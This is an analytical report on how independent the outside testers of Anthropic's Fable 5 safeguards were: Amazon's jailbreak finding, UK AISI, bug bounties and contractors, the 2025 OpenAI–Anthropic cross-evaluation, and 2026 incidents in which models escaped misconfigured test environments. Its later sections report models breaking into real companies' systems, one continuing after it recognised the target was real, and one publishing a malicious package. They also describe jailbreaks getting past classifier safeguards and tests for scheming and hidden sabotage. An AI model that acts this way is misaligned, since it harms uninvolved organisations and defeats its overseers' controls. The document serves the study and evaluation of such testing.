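Amazon arguably counts as a third party. Amazon and Anthropic are separate companies, Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and nobody has reported that Anthropic commissioned, paid for or directed the tests. Amazon therefore meets ISO/IEC's narrow definition of independence, which concerns only control and authority. It also reported a finding that hurt Anthropic despite having strong financial reasons to protect the company, as a good independent tester would.

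If officials had asked Amazon to run the tests, a possibility that Nolan leaves open, the case for calling its finding a third-party assessment would be slightly stronger, because Anthropic would have had no say in who tested its product. But Amazon would still have had all its ties to Anthropic, and the government would have picked a tester with a large stake in the result.

The main argument against third-party status is that Amazon was a customer and so had a user interest in the model. ISO/IEC's definitions apply to the person or organisation that carries out the assessment, so Amazon's user interest counts even if its researchers were acting as security specialists rather than as customers.

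Amazon's equity in Anthropic is a further problem under the broader definition of independence, which includes financial and operational ties. Financial auditors generally may not own shares in the companies they audit, and Anthropic's later rules for outside evaluators exclude people who hold its equity.

The commercial relationship is unusual because the developer depends so heavily on the tester. The common worry about paid assessors is that they will go easy on a developer because they need its next contract. Amazon earns money from Anthropic, but Anthropic also needs Amazon's chips, data centres and sales channel. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that relying on a few partners "could give rise to conflicts of interest", Reuters reports. A developer in this position might hesitate to challenge its supplier's findings. Anthropic did publicly dispute the jailbreak's severity, though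 it did not name Amazon until the controls were ending.

Amazon would have to end most of its relationship with Anthropic before it could arguably be called a third party. If it sold all its Anthropic shares, it would still be a second party because it uses and distributes Claude. If it also stopped using Claude and removed it from Bedrock, it might meet ISO/IEC 17000's definition of a third party, but it would still fail the stricter rules for a type A inspection body because it makes competing models.

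Amazon is harder to rule out as a first party. ISO/IEC place those who invest in or promote the object being assessed on the provider's side, and Amazon both invests in Anthropic and promotes Claude to its cloud customers. But Anthropic develops Fable 5 and decides how its safeguards work. Anthropic told Reuters that it is the "principal" even in sales through cloud marketplaces, because it sets the prices and delivers the service. On that account, Amazon is closer to a sales agent than to the model's provider. Amazon also took its complaint to the government, which made it much more like a worried customer than a manufacturer testing its own product. "Second-party" is therefore the better label, although a strict reader of the ISO/IEC notes could defend "first-party".

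### Whether the report was an assessment of the model

The experiment that Moussouris describes took planning, since it used planted flaws and compared several models, so the word "finding" may wrongly suggest that Amazon's researchers discovered the jailbreak by chance. They also had a stated expectation to test against, which was that Fable 5's classifiers would block searches for vulnerabilities. That expectation is a requirement in ISO/IEC's broad sense. Amazon checked this one requirement and found a case where the model did not meet it.

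The report still falls well short of an assessment of Fable 5. It covers one way around the cybersecurity safeguards and gives no information about others, such as those for biology. There is no sign that Amazon chose a protocol before it started or set criteria for how serious a result would have to be. No one has published the number of attempts, so an outsider cannot tell whether the technique worked nearly every time or once in two hundred tries, and those results would call for different responses.

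The description "second-party finding" therefore needs a small qualification, because Amazon ran a methodical test of one safeguard, and an assessor could include such a test in an assessment of the whole model. Neither Amazon nor the government has publicly claimed it was more than that. But the government restricted the whole model, along with its sister model Mythos 5, after receiving a report of this kind.

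### Why a finding can be sound without being independent

A successful jailbreak and a failed search for one are very different kinds of evidence. If a tester reports a working jailbreak, another person with access to the model can follow the same steps and see whether it works. The tester's motives then matter very little, even if the tester is a rival that hoped to embarrass the developer.

If a tester reports finding nothing, nobody can confirm it in this way. A second search that also finds nothing only adds more hours of looking, and the reliability of the result still depends on how good the search was.

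A simple model gives the chance that testers miss a flaw. Suppose a flaw exists and testers find it at a constant average rate of r per hour. If we divide T hours of testing into n short intervals, the chance of finding nothing in one interval is about 1 − rT/n, and the chance of finding nothing in any of them is about (1 − rT/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−rT), which is the chance that the testers miss the flaw in all T hours.

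CyberScoop reports that, according to Anthropic, internal and external teams spent 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. The following rates are purely illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones:

- If testers would find a flaw once every 500 hours on average, rT is 2, and they have a 14% chance of missing it in 1,000 hours.
- If they would find it once every 5,000 hours, rT is 0.2, and the chance of missing it is 82%.

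In its June statement, Anthropic reported thousands of hours of testing across a wider group of testers, which is better. But even after 3,000 hours, testers would miss the harder flaw 55% of the time, and they would need about 15,000 hours to bring that down to 5%. By the same formula, testers who find nothing in 1,000 hours can rule out, with 95% confidence, only flaws they would find more often than about once every 330 hours.

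Attackers do not face the same limit, because there may be many of them. If 1,000 people with the testers' skill each spent ten hours on the model after its release, the chance that at least one would find the harder flaw would be 1 − e^(−2), or 86%.

In real searches, testers copy each other's ideas, so their thousandth hour is probably worth less than their first, which would make the formula too optimistic. The rate also depends on skill. The UK AISI team that broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours presumably had a much higher rate than an average tester would.

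Independence matters most when testers report finding nothing, because readers have to take their skill and effort on trust. A team that wants the model released can choose familiar attacks or stop early without lying, and its published result will look the same as one from a thorough search. Amazon reported that it had found something, so its ties to Anthropic weaken its evidence less than they would have if it had declared Fable 5 safe.

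In practice, though, few people could repeat Amazon's test. Outsiders had access to the original version of Fable 5 for less than four days, and almost none of them knew about the report then. The version that came back in July blocks the technique in nearly all cases. The government's directive stopped the independent checks that would have been most useful in judging it.

The best confirmation comes from Anthropic, which had the most to gain from denying that the jailbreak worked. On June 30 Anthropic wrote that Amazon's researchers "had found a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards". It also measured how often its new classifier blocked the technique, which it could hardly have done without running the technique itself. Moussouris does not dispute what Fable 5 did, but she denies that it was a bypass because she disagrees about what the safeguards should stop.

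### What repeating a jailbreak cannot settle

Repeating a jailbreak shows that it exists, and perhaps how reliably it works. It does not show how much harm an attacker could do with it. The draft severity scale that Anthropic proposed after the episode makes the difference clear. Besides capability gain, it has three criteria:

- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works for
- ease of weaponization, or how much human effort an attack would still need
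- discoverability, or how easily someone could obtain the technique

A team that repeats the jailbreak will learn something about the effort involved. To measure capability gain, it also has to give the same tasks to other models and tools. According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers compared Fable 5 only with other Anthropic models, so readers of their report alone could not tell whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would do the same work without a jailbreak. Anthropic later supplied that comparison.

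A tester's interests can influence which models a report compares, even when every statement in the report is true. Amazon may have left out OpenAI's models for an innocent reason, such as a plan to study only Anthropic's safeguards, or because it does business with OpenAI. An outsider cannot tell which. A tester without ties to either developer would not have raised this question. Similar doubts will apply to the severity scale, because Amazon and Anthropic, which were on opposite sides of this episode, are drafting it with Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

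Repeating the jailbreak also can't help anyone learn why Amazon reported it when it did. The timing mattered because officials were already worried about Mythos, and the same report might have caused much less alarm a few months earlier.

### Google's Project Zero

Software companies have long tested each other's products. The best-known example is Project Zero, a team Google set up in 2014 to look for unknown flaws in widely used software. It has found many in Apple's and Microsoft's operating systems. Google makes competing products, so Project Zero could not be a type A inspection body for either. Its findings still carry a lot of weight, largely because it publishes enough technical detail for other specialists to check them.

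Project Zero also follows a fixed disclosure policy, which makes it much harder for Google to time a disclosure to hurt a rival. The team normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker does so in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. If the maker misses the deadline, the team publishes anyway. The team applies the same policy to Google's own products.

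It does not prevent every dispute. In January 2015 Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. In 2019 the team described a series of attacks on iPhones through hacked websites. Apple said it had already fixed the flaws but accused Google of giving a false impression of mass exploitation. By Apple's account, the attacks involved fewer than a dozen websites, aimed at the Uyghur community, and lasted about two months rather than two years. As with Fable 5, the companies agreed that the flaws existed but disagreed about how serious the threat had been.

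Amazon's report had fewer of the features that make Project Zero's work credible. Amazon had no known published policy on when or to whom it would disclose a jailbreak, and its report appears to remain unpublished. Amazon also took its finding to senior officials within two days of the model's release. Project Zero usually tells the maker first and the public later, which leaves time for a fix before anyone else has to act.

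A 90-day wait would be too long for a jailbreak that gave attackers Mythos's full abilities. Project Zero itself allows only seven days when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, though that is still far longer than the 90 minutes officials reportedly gave Anthropic.

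## What other outside testers found in Claude Fable 5

Amazon's researchers were among the outsiders who attacked Fable 5's safeguards. UK AISI, several private firms and an unknown number of bounty hunters did so before the release. Most public information about their work comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Other people attacked the model uninvited after the release, most visibly a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator. One tester got no harmful answers and another had a jailbreak within hours, largely because they used different methods.

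### Who tested the safeguards before the release

Anthropic wrote a set of realistic hacking tasks, such as developing ransomware or compromising a target system, and gave some of them to outside firms. It chose tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so if a tester failed, it was probably because of the safeguards rather than the model's lack of ability.

Many of these testers attacked Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards added, rather than Fable 5 itself. The safeguards were not identical because their first stage is a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, and Anthropic has to train a separate probe for each model. The probe passes suspicious traffic to a second classifier, and the two together determine whether to block the conversation. UK AISI and one unnamed partner received the final version of Fable 5's safeguards.

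Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, hosted a public and a private bug bounty. The private firms Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and ALICE tested the safeguards separately.

| Tester | Target | Time | Terms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days; unfinished at release | Free choice of methods; no payment mentioned | A jailbreak for single questions; partial success on longer tasks |
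| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 1,000 hours (estimate) | Rewards for jailbreaks; amounts unpublished | Two task-specific jailbreaks, none universal |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | Unpublished; 2,000 submissions | Rewards, later hourly pay | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two efforts of about five days each | Example tasks from Anthropic; payment unpublished | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
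| 10a Labs | Probably Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | One ransomware task; payment unpublished | No jailbreak |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Unpublished | Example tasks from Anthropic; payment unpublished | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests, no task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's final safeguards | Unpublished | Open-ended; payment unpublished | No harmful answers to single requests |
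| US government | Fable 5's safeguards | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |

Anthropic published all of these results. It printed UK AISI's findings in the institute's own words, including the caveats. It summarised the private firms' findings itself, so a reader cannot tell whether Trajectory Labs, for example, would have described its jailbreak as more serious.

The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, reviewed Anthropic's system card instead of testing the model. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with others from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable they are. Such a review can show whether a developer has published enough for outsiders to check its claims, but it provides no new evidence about whether the safeguards work.

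### The 1,000-hour bug bounty

Anthropic wrote in its launch post that the bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing. CyberScoop later wrote that teams had spent the 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5. According to the card, though, participants spent those hours attacking Opus 4.8 in the public competition.

Anthropic estimated the hours from about 100,000 attempts, which works out to an average of 36 seconds each, so most attempts cannot have involved much work. The private competition, which tested Fable 5 itself, drew only 2,000 submissions. At the same average pace, that would be about 20 hours of effort. Its participants may have worked longer on each submission, but Anthropic gives no figure.

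Participants also had weaker tools than a determined attacker would have. They could not run highly automated attacks because they had no access to the API, the interface that lets software send requests to the model. They also could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after the safeguards blocked them. Anthropic's own automated attacker could, and it got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their normal safeguards. Anthropic considers the 5% unimportant because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. This first-party test still found failures in Fable 5 that the private bounty did not.

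A bounty gives people a strong reason to look for failures. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced an earlier bounty of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of the safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But people who are paid only for success may stop once it looks unlikely. Anthropic found the private bounty on Fable 5 so difficult for participants that it paid them by the hour to continue, partly to keep them engaged.

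The public bounty supports the limited claim that safeguards much like Fable 5's held up well against a large number of attacks, most of them quick and manual. The private bounty adds little evidence because few people took part, and only for a short time.

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic gave a larger total of "thousands of hours" for all testers, including its own staff. Outside testing with a published duration adds up to little more than 1,000 hours, unless the private firms used large teams. The rest must be Anthropic's own testing or testing whose length it has not published.

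### What the private firms found

Trajectory Labs had the most success of the private firms. It found a strategy that got Opus 4.8, running with safeguards like Fable 5's, to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. The firm had developed the strategy against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. It also spent about five days on a published attack method but didn't find a universal jailbreak. It did get some answers to single requests and made limited progress on longer tasks.

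The Firefox result is evidence that the safeguards failed, because Anthropic had chosen a task they should block. It may also understate the danger. In Anthropic's own Firefox test, with safeguards off, Opus 4.8 produced a full working exploit in 8.8% of trials and Mythos 5 did so in 88.4%. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, so an attacker who could use the strategy on Fable 5 would get a much more capable assistant than Trajectory Labs had. Nobody has reported whether the strategy works on Fable 5. The five days of expert work are also some evidence for Anthropic's claim that jailbreaks take a lot of effort to produce.

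10a Labs and the unnamed partner mostly tried attacks that other people had already developed. 10a Labs used established techniques on one ransomware task. The partner tested harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences, with and without 30 public jailbreaks. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 complied with none of the requests.

UK AISI, by contrast, got Fable 5 to answer single questions about hacking within hours. The two results are compatible because AISI developed its own jailbreak. The partner's result supports the claim that Fable 5 resists attackers who copy known jailbreaks from the internet, but it is much weaker evidence that the model resists attackers who can invent new ones.

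### Whether UK AISI found a universal jailbreak

On June 12 Anthropic wrote that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. Two weeks later CNAS wrote that, according to the card, UK AISI had developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations (one question and one answer) within hours and extended it within days to agentic work, in which the model uses software tools over many steps.

The two statements can both be true. AISI wrote in the card that its first jailbreak drew answers to single questions "in domains like vulnerability discovery and exploitation". After about two more days, AISI had jailbreaks that "sometimes enabled multiple steps of malicious agentic tool-calls". But the testers could not reliably get the model to complete a long task, and CNAS leaves that limit out of its summary.

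Whether AISI's first jailbreak was universal depends on the definition. CNAS requires only that the same added text work across many different requests. The jailbreak may have met that test, since it worked on more than one kind of question, though AISI did not say how many. Anthropic's definition in the card is stricter. It requires a jailbreak to unblock most or all cyber tasks at once, including some that take many steps.

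AISI uses the term "universal jailbreak" much as Anthropic does. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his AISI team's work before Fable 5, Xander Davies described universal jailbreaks as ones that let users carry out harmful processes requiring many interactions with the model. By that definition, AISI had not found one when Fable 5 came out.

The distinction matters because much of the danger in Mythos-class models comes from their ability to link many steps. AISI separately tested an early version of Mythos 5 on simulated computer networks. In six of ten attempts on one company network, the model completed the whole attack by finding and combining weaknesses across several machines. An attacker who can get only single answers still has to combine them without the model's help. AISI's networks had no active defenders, so the result shows what the model could do to a small, poorly protected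 network rather than a well-defended one.

Anthropic's public wording became less careful over time. In the launch post, Anthropic wrote that outside organisations had found no universal jailbreak "on long-form agentic tasks so far" and that AISI had made progress towards one. Its June 12 statement omitted both qualifications. On June 30, Anthropic repeated that nobody had found a universal jailbreak but did not report how AISI's unfinished test ended.

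Anthropic's claims about smaller jailbreaks are harder to defend. On June 12 it said all the potential jailbreaks disclosed to it were harmless or minor. On June 30 it said those reported so far had reached only its safety margin or, at worst, ambiguous requests. AISI's description of help with exploitation and malicious tool use sounds more serious. In a post after the model's return, Anthropic listed exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block. Anthropic may have meant only jailbreaks reported after the launch, or it may have judged that the output AISI obtained gave attackers little help, but it did not explain.

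Anthropic predicted in the card that the classifiers would "hold up for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". In AISI's test, they lasted a few hours for single questions but the whole test, about two days, for complete long tasks. The prediction was therefore wrong if it covered single answers, and the test was too short to settle it for long tasks.

AISI cautioned that its times do not measure how strong Fable 5's safeguards are relative to others, because it had little time to test and had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks. CNAS mentions the result directly after AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, but readers cannot tell from the two times which model was better protected. AISI's work supports the conclusion that Fable 5's safeguards failed on single questions, but only a provisional conclusion that they held on long tasks.

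### The US government's tests

Anthropic also listed the US government among the organisations that tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. The card's account of those tests includes no US agency, unless the unnamed partner is one. The only known result from a US agency is CAISI's view, which Anthropic later summarised in one sentence.

Without knowing the government's methods, hours or findings, outsiders cannot use its pre-launch tests to show that the safeguards held or failed. The tests could still have been very useful in June, because if government testers had already spent weeks on the safeguards, officials had their own results to compare with Amazon's report. Outsiders cannot tell whether the officials who made the decision saw those results.

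### The dispute over Pliny's claim

Within two days of the launch, the pseudonymous researcher Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. He had no known tie to Anthropic.

Anthropic disputed the claim. According to Eduard Kovacs, an editor at the trade publication SecurityWeek, the company examined the examples Pliny had shared and concluded that some did not come from Fable 5. It said the others contained only general information from public sources and would give little help to anyone planning real harm. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content.

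Pliny could plausibly have mistaken an answer from Opus 4.8 for one from Fable 5. Anthropic's apps notify users when Opus 4.8 has answered a blocked request, but someone who misses the notice could easily credit the answer to Fable 5. Anthropic can check its records to see which model answered, but outsiders have to take its word. This confusion is less likely in tests through the API, which by default returns a refusal when a request is blocked.

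Anthropic also concedes that some of the answers in the examples came from Fable 5, and argues that they were not dangerous. Anyone with the answers could check whether the same information was already public. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and no neutral expert is known to have repeated the assessment.

SecurityWeek also reported Anthropic's argument that its safeguards are separate from the model, so a user who overcomes the model's refusals has not disabled the safeguards. This describes the design fairly but does not settle the dispute. If Fable 5 gave Pliny a harmful answer, the classifiers must have either missed it or passed it as acceptable, and someone would have to examine the answer to tell which.

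The usage review is weaker evidence than it may seem. Anthropic had records to search because it keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, but it hoped to find nothing, and a prompt that fools a classifier during a conversation might also fool an automated search of the records afterwards.

No independent confirmation of either side's account appears to be public. To confirm one, a neutral tester would have needed to run Pliny's prompts before the June 12 suspension and record which model answered.

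A paid tester with a protocol, such as 10a Labs, works for a known number of hours on a task the developer chose, and the developer can report the result even if the tester finds nothing. Pliny chose his own targets and methods and had no contract to protect. But jailbreakers get far more attention for announcing that they broke a new model than for announcing that they couldn't, so his posts could never have supported a claim that the model resists jailbreaks. They could have supported a claim that its safeguards failed if a neutral party had repeated his results, but on the public record they support neither claim.

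Claims like Pliny's can also be true without contradicting a developer's report. Davies said in his talk that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse but only about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model on other harmful subjects, because companies concentrate their defences on a few areas. Fable 5's new classifiers mainly cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. A harmful answer on another subject would still be a failure, but not of the safeguards that Anthropic relied on to release a Mythos-class model.

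Jailbreakers also often publish a model's system prompt, the hidden instructions its developer gives it. Anthropic does not treat this as a cybersecurity risk and publishes its own system prompts, so getting Fable 5 to reveal one would be weak evidence of a serious bypass.

### Other tests after the release

0DIN, a company that sells AI security services, made a bolder claim than Pliny's. Its *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports that 11 jailbreaks already in its catalogue worked on Fable 5 within hours of the release. The unnamed partner in Anthropic's card had tried 30 public jailbreaks and got no harmful answers. The results may differ because the two testers used different techniques, or because 0DIN counted answers on subjects outside cybersecurity. 0DIN is independent in the sense that Anthropic did not choose it, but it has a commercial reason to report a high number.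 Its count, like Pliny's posts, needs an outside check before it can support a claim of failure.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a preprint dated June 16, is closer to a formal evaluation. It describes tests of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack, an open-source toolkit and 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. A study with a fixed set of requests can support a claim that a model is vulnerable, or a limited claim that it resists attack, because it counts both failed and successful attacks.

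## Tests by rival developers and paid contractors

A tester with a commercial interest can still plan a test carefully. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models by agreement, although each might win customers if the other's models looked unsafe. Irregular, a security company in Tel Aviv, builds hacking tests for the developers that pay it. In 2026, several models taking Irregular's tests broke into real companies' systems. The tests between OpenAI and Anthropic and those built by Irregular covered far more than a single jailbreak does, but the testers were not independent.

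### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results on August 27. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI (2025) describes its own.

The exercise covered GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic. All six models were already public, so no release depended on the results.

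Each company tested the other's models through the public API, and both relaxed some of the safety filters outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore mostly concern the refusals that developers train into a model, and offer little evidence about classifiers, the main safeguard in the dispute over Fable 5. The testers also had less access than a developer's own staff. Anthropic could not read the private reasoning that some OpenAI models produce before they answer, so it left out every test that relied on that reasoning.

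OpenAI tested how the models handled conflicting instructions, resisted jailbreaks and avoided inventing facts. It also tested for scheming, such as breaking a promise to a supervisor and then lying about it. For the main jailbreak test, it tried 60 questions that its policies prohibit in about 20 variations each, or roughly 1,200 attempts per model. An automated grader rated the harmfulness of each answer, and the main score averaged only the worst tenth of the attempts. A model that gave fully harmful answers to 5% of attempts and harmless answers to the rest would therefore score 0.5, instead of the 0.95 it would get if all attempts were averaged.

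The Claude models, o3 and o4-mini all resisted most attempts, though each failed at least a few times. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 failed more often. Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but when OpenAI's researchers read a large selection of the errors, they concluded that the grader had caused most of the gap. In one case, Opus 4 was asked how a landlord could conceal his prejudice against disabled and elderly tenants. It replied with lawful criteria for choosing tenants, and the grader counted the reply as a failure.

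In OpenAI's other tests, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores for keeping a password secret. When asked factual questions without web access, the Claude models made few false claims but refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI also tested for scheming by running 13 simulated scenarios 100 times each, and found almost no difference between the two companies' models. A hundred runs can still miss rare behaviour, since a model that schemes 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of not scheming in any of them.

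Anthropic mainly used long simulated conversations and tasks to look for flattery, self-preservation, whistleblowing, help with misuse and the ability to evade oversight. In its largest test, an agent built on Claude played the user in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 scored the transcripts, usually without being told which model was being tested. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests, such as planning an attack on a sporting event. On most measures, o3 matched or beat Anthropic's own models, but it resisted misuse no better than they did when a second Claude-based agent investigated each model 50 times.

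Both companies warned against precise comparisons. Anthropic had built its tools for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with them in about 6% of transcripts. OpenAI likewise knew its own models much better than Anthropic's.

Both companies had released several newer generations of models by June 2026, so the results don't cover their latest models. It is unclear whether the companies have repeated the exercise. OpenAI wrote about making "future iterations" easier, whereas Bowman and colleagues expected closely coordinated tests to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety work, because they take a lot of organising and often require expertise in unfamiliar models.

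### What reciprocity adds and what it risks

Companies that make frontier models know more than most organisations about how to attack them. A rival developer also has a reason to search hard for flaws, because it may gain from what it finds. When two developers test each other's models, each can also learn about its own products. Bowman and colleagues write that Anthropic learned about its models' limitations from OpenAI's tests and improved its own tools by testing OpenAI's models.

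In this exercise, the choice of tests often put the tester's own models at a disadvantage, rather than favouring them as one might expect from a competitor. OpenAI had developed almost all its scheming scenarios by looking for failures in its own smaller reasoning models, and Anthropic had designed some scenarios around Claude's known problems. If a team collects 100 prompts because each one made model A fail, model A will fail all 100 by construction, while model B's failure rate will show only how many of A's weaknesses it shares. Model B may have other weaknesses that nobody has looked for. A fair comparison would need an equally thorough search for each model's own weaknesses.

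Mutual restraint is harder to detect. Each company knew that the other was about to report on its models, so a company that wrote a harsh report could expect one in return. The companies also exchanged results before publication. Anthropic said this was to prevent major misunderstandings, which is sensible, but it also gave each side a chance to ask for gentler wording.

There is no evidence that either company held back, and the reports contain findings that a cautious or hostile rival might have left out. Anthropic described GPT-4.1 giving detailed help with weapons. It also reported that Claude models succeeded at hidden sabotage much more often than OpenAI's, though it attributed most of the difference to its test set-up. OpenAI corrected its jailbreak results in Claude's favour. But a company that held back would mainly skip tests or leave out results, and readers cannot see what is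 missing. If the companies had published a list of tests before running them, readers could have checked that every result appeared.

A rival developer's claim to be a third party is open to dispute. A reciprocal testing agreement weakens that claim further because it creates an operational tie, with each developer depending on the other for access and fair treatment.

### The misconfigured tests of 2026

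Irregular has no competing frontier model to promote, but it earns its money from the companies whose models it tests. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that it was founded in 2023 as Pattern Labs, raised $80 million in 2025 and has said it makes millions in annual revenue. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google.

According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company runs at least thousands of simulated attacks before a release, generally on both the new model and a baseline model for comparison, and typically finishes within 48 to 72 hours. One scenario tests whether a model can help a malicious employee get into a company's production database. Irregular's engineers invented that company's name without noticing that it matched a real web domain, and the test machines had internet access by mistake.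 In a handful of runs, models left the simulated network and attacked the real site.

Anthropic discovered the problem because of an unrelated incident. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which turned up six runs in which Claude had broken into real systems. The earliest dated from April:

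- In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It continued after recognising that the system was real.
- In one run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it.
- In one run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

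Anthropic told Irregular on July 27. Irregular was involved in the cases at all four developers, but the companies learned of them and disclosed them in different ways.

| Developer | What its model reached | Who misconfigured the test | Who found out | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations | Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" with Irregular | Anthropic | Anthropic announced it on July 30 |
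| OpenAI | One website | OpenAI blames a misconfiguration in Irregular's test environment | Irregular, which told OpenAI on July 29 | OpenAI announced it on August 4 |
| Meta | One outside service | Irregular, according to Meta | Irregular, which told Meta | The Information reported it on August 5 and Meta confirmed it |
| Google | Three companies, in May | Irregular, according to press reports | Irregular, which told Google in late July | Google confirmed it on September 18 after questions from The Wall Street Journal |

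OpenAI's case is described by the company itself (OpenAI, 2026). Meta promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*). In Google's case, Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* attributes the misconfiguration to Irregular, and Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* gives the order of the Journal's report and Google's confirmation.

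Irregular traces the mistake to a single test scenario, but Anthropic writes that its three incidents each involved a different scenario, so the unintended internet access probably affected more than one. The accounts may differ because Irregular's page focuses on the scenario with the matching name.

The break-ins were easy to miss because they occurred in only six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer picking runs at random would have had to read about 55,000 of them (39%) to have a 95% chance of finding at least one break-in. Automated monitoring is also difficult, because a hacking test is supposed to generate traffic that looks like an attack. But checking whether the machines could reach the internet before the tests began would have taken much less work than reading the records afterwards.

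A government tester, UK AISI, had a similar problem in the same month. In a test that started on July 25, it deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, but it did not tell them how they could and could not use the connection. OpenAI reports that AISI identified 19 events outside the permitted scope, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. AISI is not a paid contractor, so commercial ties are a poor explanation for badly controlled tests. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers within three days, while Irregular's problem went undetected from April until July.

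### What a contract can settle

None of the developers appears to have published its contract with Irregular, but their statements give some idea of what the contracts covered and left unclear.

The first uncertainty is who carried out the assessment. Anthropic writes that its outside partners provide "independent, third-party assessments", and Meta called Irregular an independent testing company. But in the runs that went wrong, Claude was following Anthropic's prompt in an environment that Irregular had built. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* also says that OpenAI and Anthropic use Irregular's test suite to assess their own models. If a developer buys a test and controls how it is run, the assessment is first-party. Irregular has a better claim to be a third party when it runs the test and draws the conclusions itself.

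A contract can also limit an outsider to reviewing work that the developer has already done. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained it further to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it. It then asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the training, which took many resources. Such a review can catch faulty reasoning, but the assessors depend on the developer's data.

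Paid testers may go easy on a customer to keep a contract. Irregular has less reason to do so because it has several customers. But developers all want results before a planned release, and a contractor known for causing delays might lose more than one customer. Nobody has shown that payment affected Irregular's results, and the mistakes of 2026 look like carelessness rather than favouritism.

The evidence on publication is more troubling. When a reporter asked Irregular on August 7 whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only customers affected, the company declined to answer because its investigation was continuing (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). By then it had already told Google about the incidents involving Gemini, if the late-July date in Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* is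 right. Google had chosen not to make those incidents public because they had caused no damage, though it informed the three breached companies and federal authorities. Irregular later said it had timed its own report to follow its customers' public comments.

Confidentiality can protect the victims of a break-in and an ongoing investigation. But here it also meant the public learned about Google's incidents about seven weeks after Google did, and only because journalists asked. An assessor that waits for its customers to speak first lacks editorial independence, even if its tests are good.

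Responsibility for the tests themselves was also unclear. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, whereas Meta attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular. Irregular promised a clearer process for documenting each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, internet access, monitoring, stop conditions and notice of incidents. A contract could have settled all of these matters before the tests began. None of the companies would tell Martin whether the affected organisations were considering legal action.

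### What planning adds to a jailbreak report

The planned tests have clear advantages over Amazon's report on Fable 5. OpenAI's jailbreak test asked every model the same questions and counted failures and successes, so readers can see how common a weakness is and whether competitors share it. Outsiders can't determine either from what is known of Amazon's report.

When one contractor gives the same test to four developers, their results are easier to compare, but an error in the test can affect all four. Separate teams using different methods would be less likely to make the same error.

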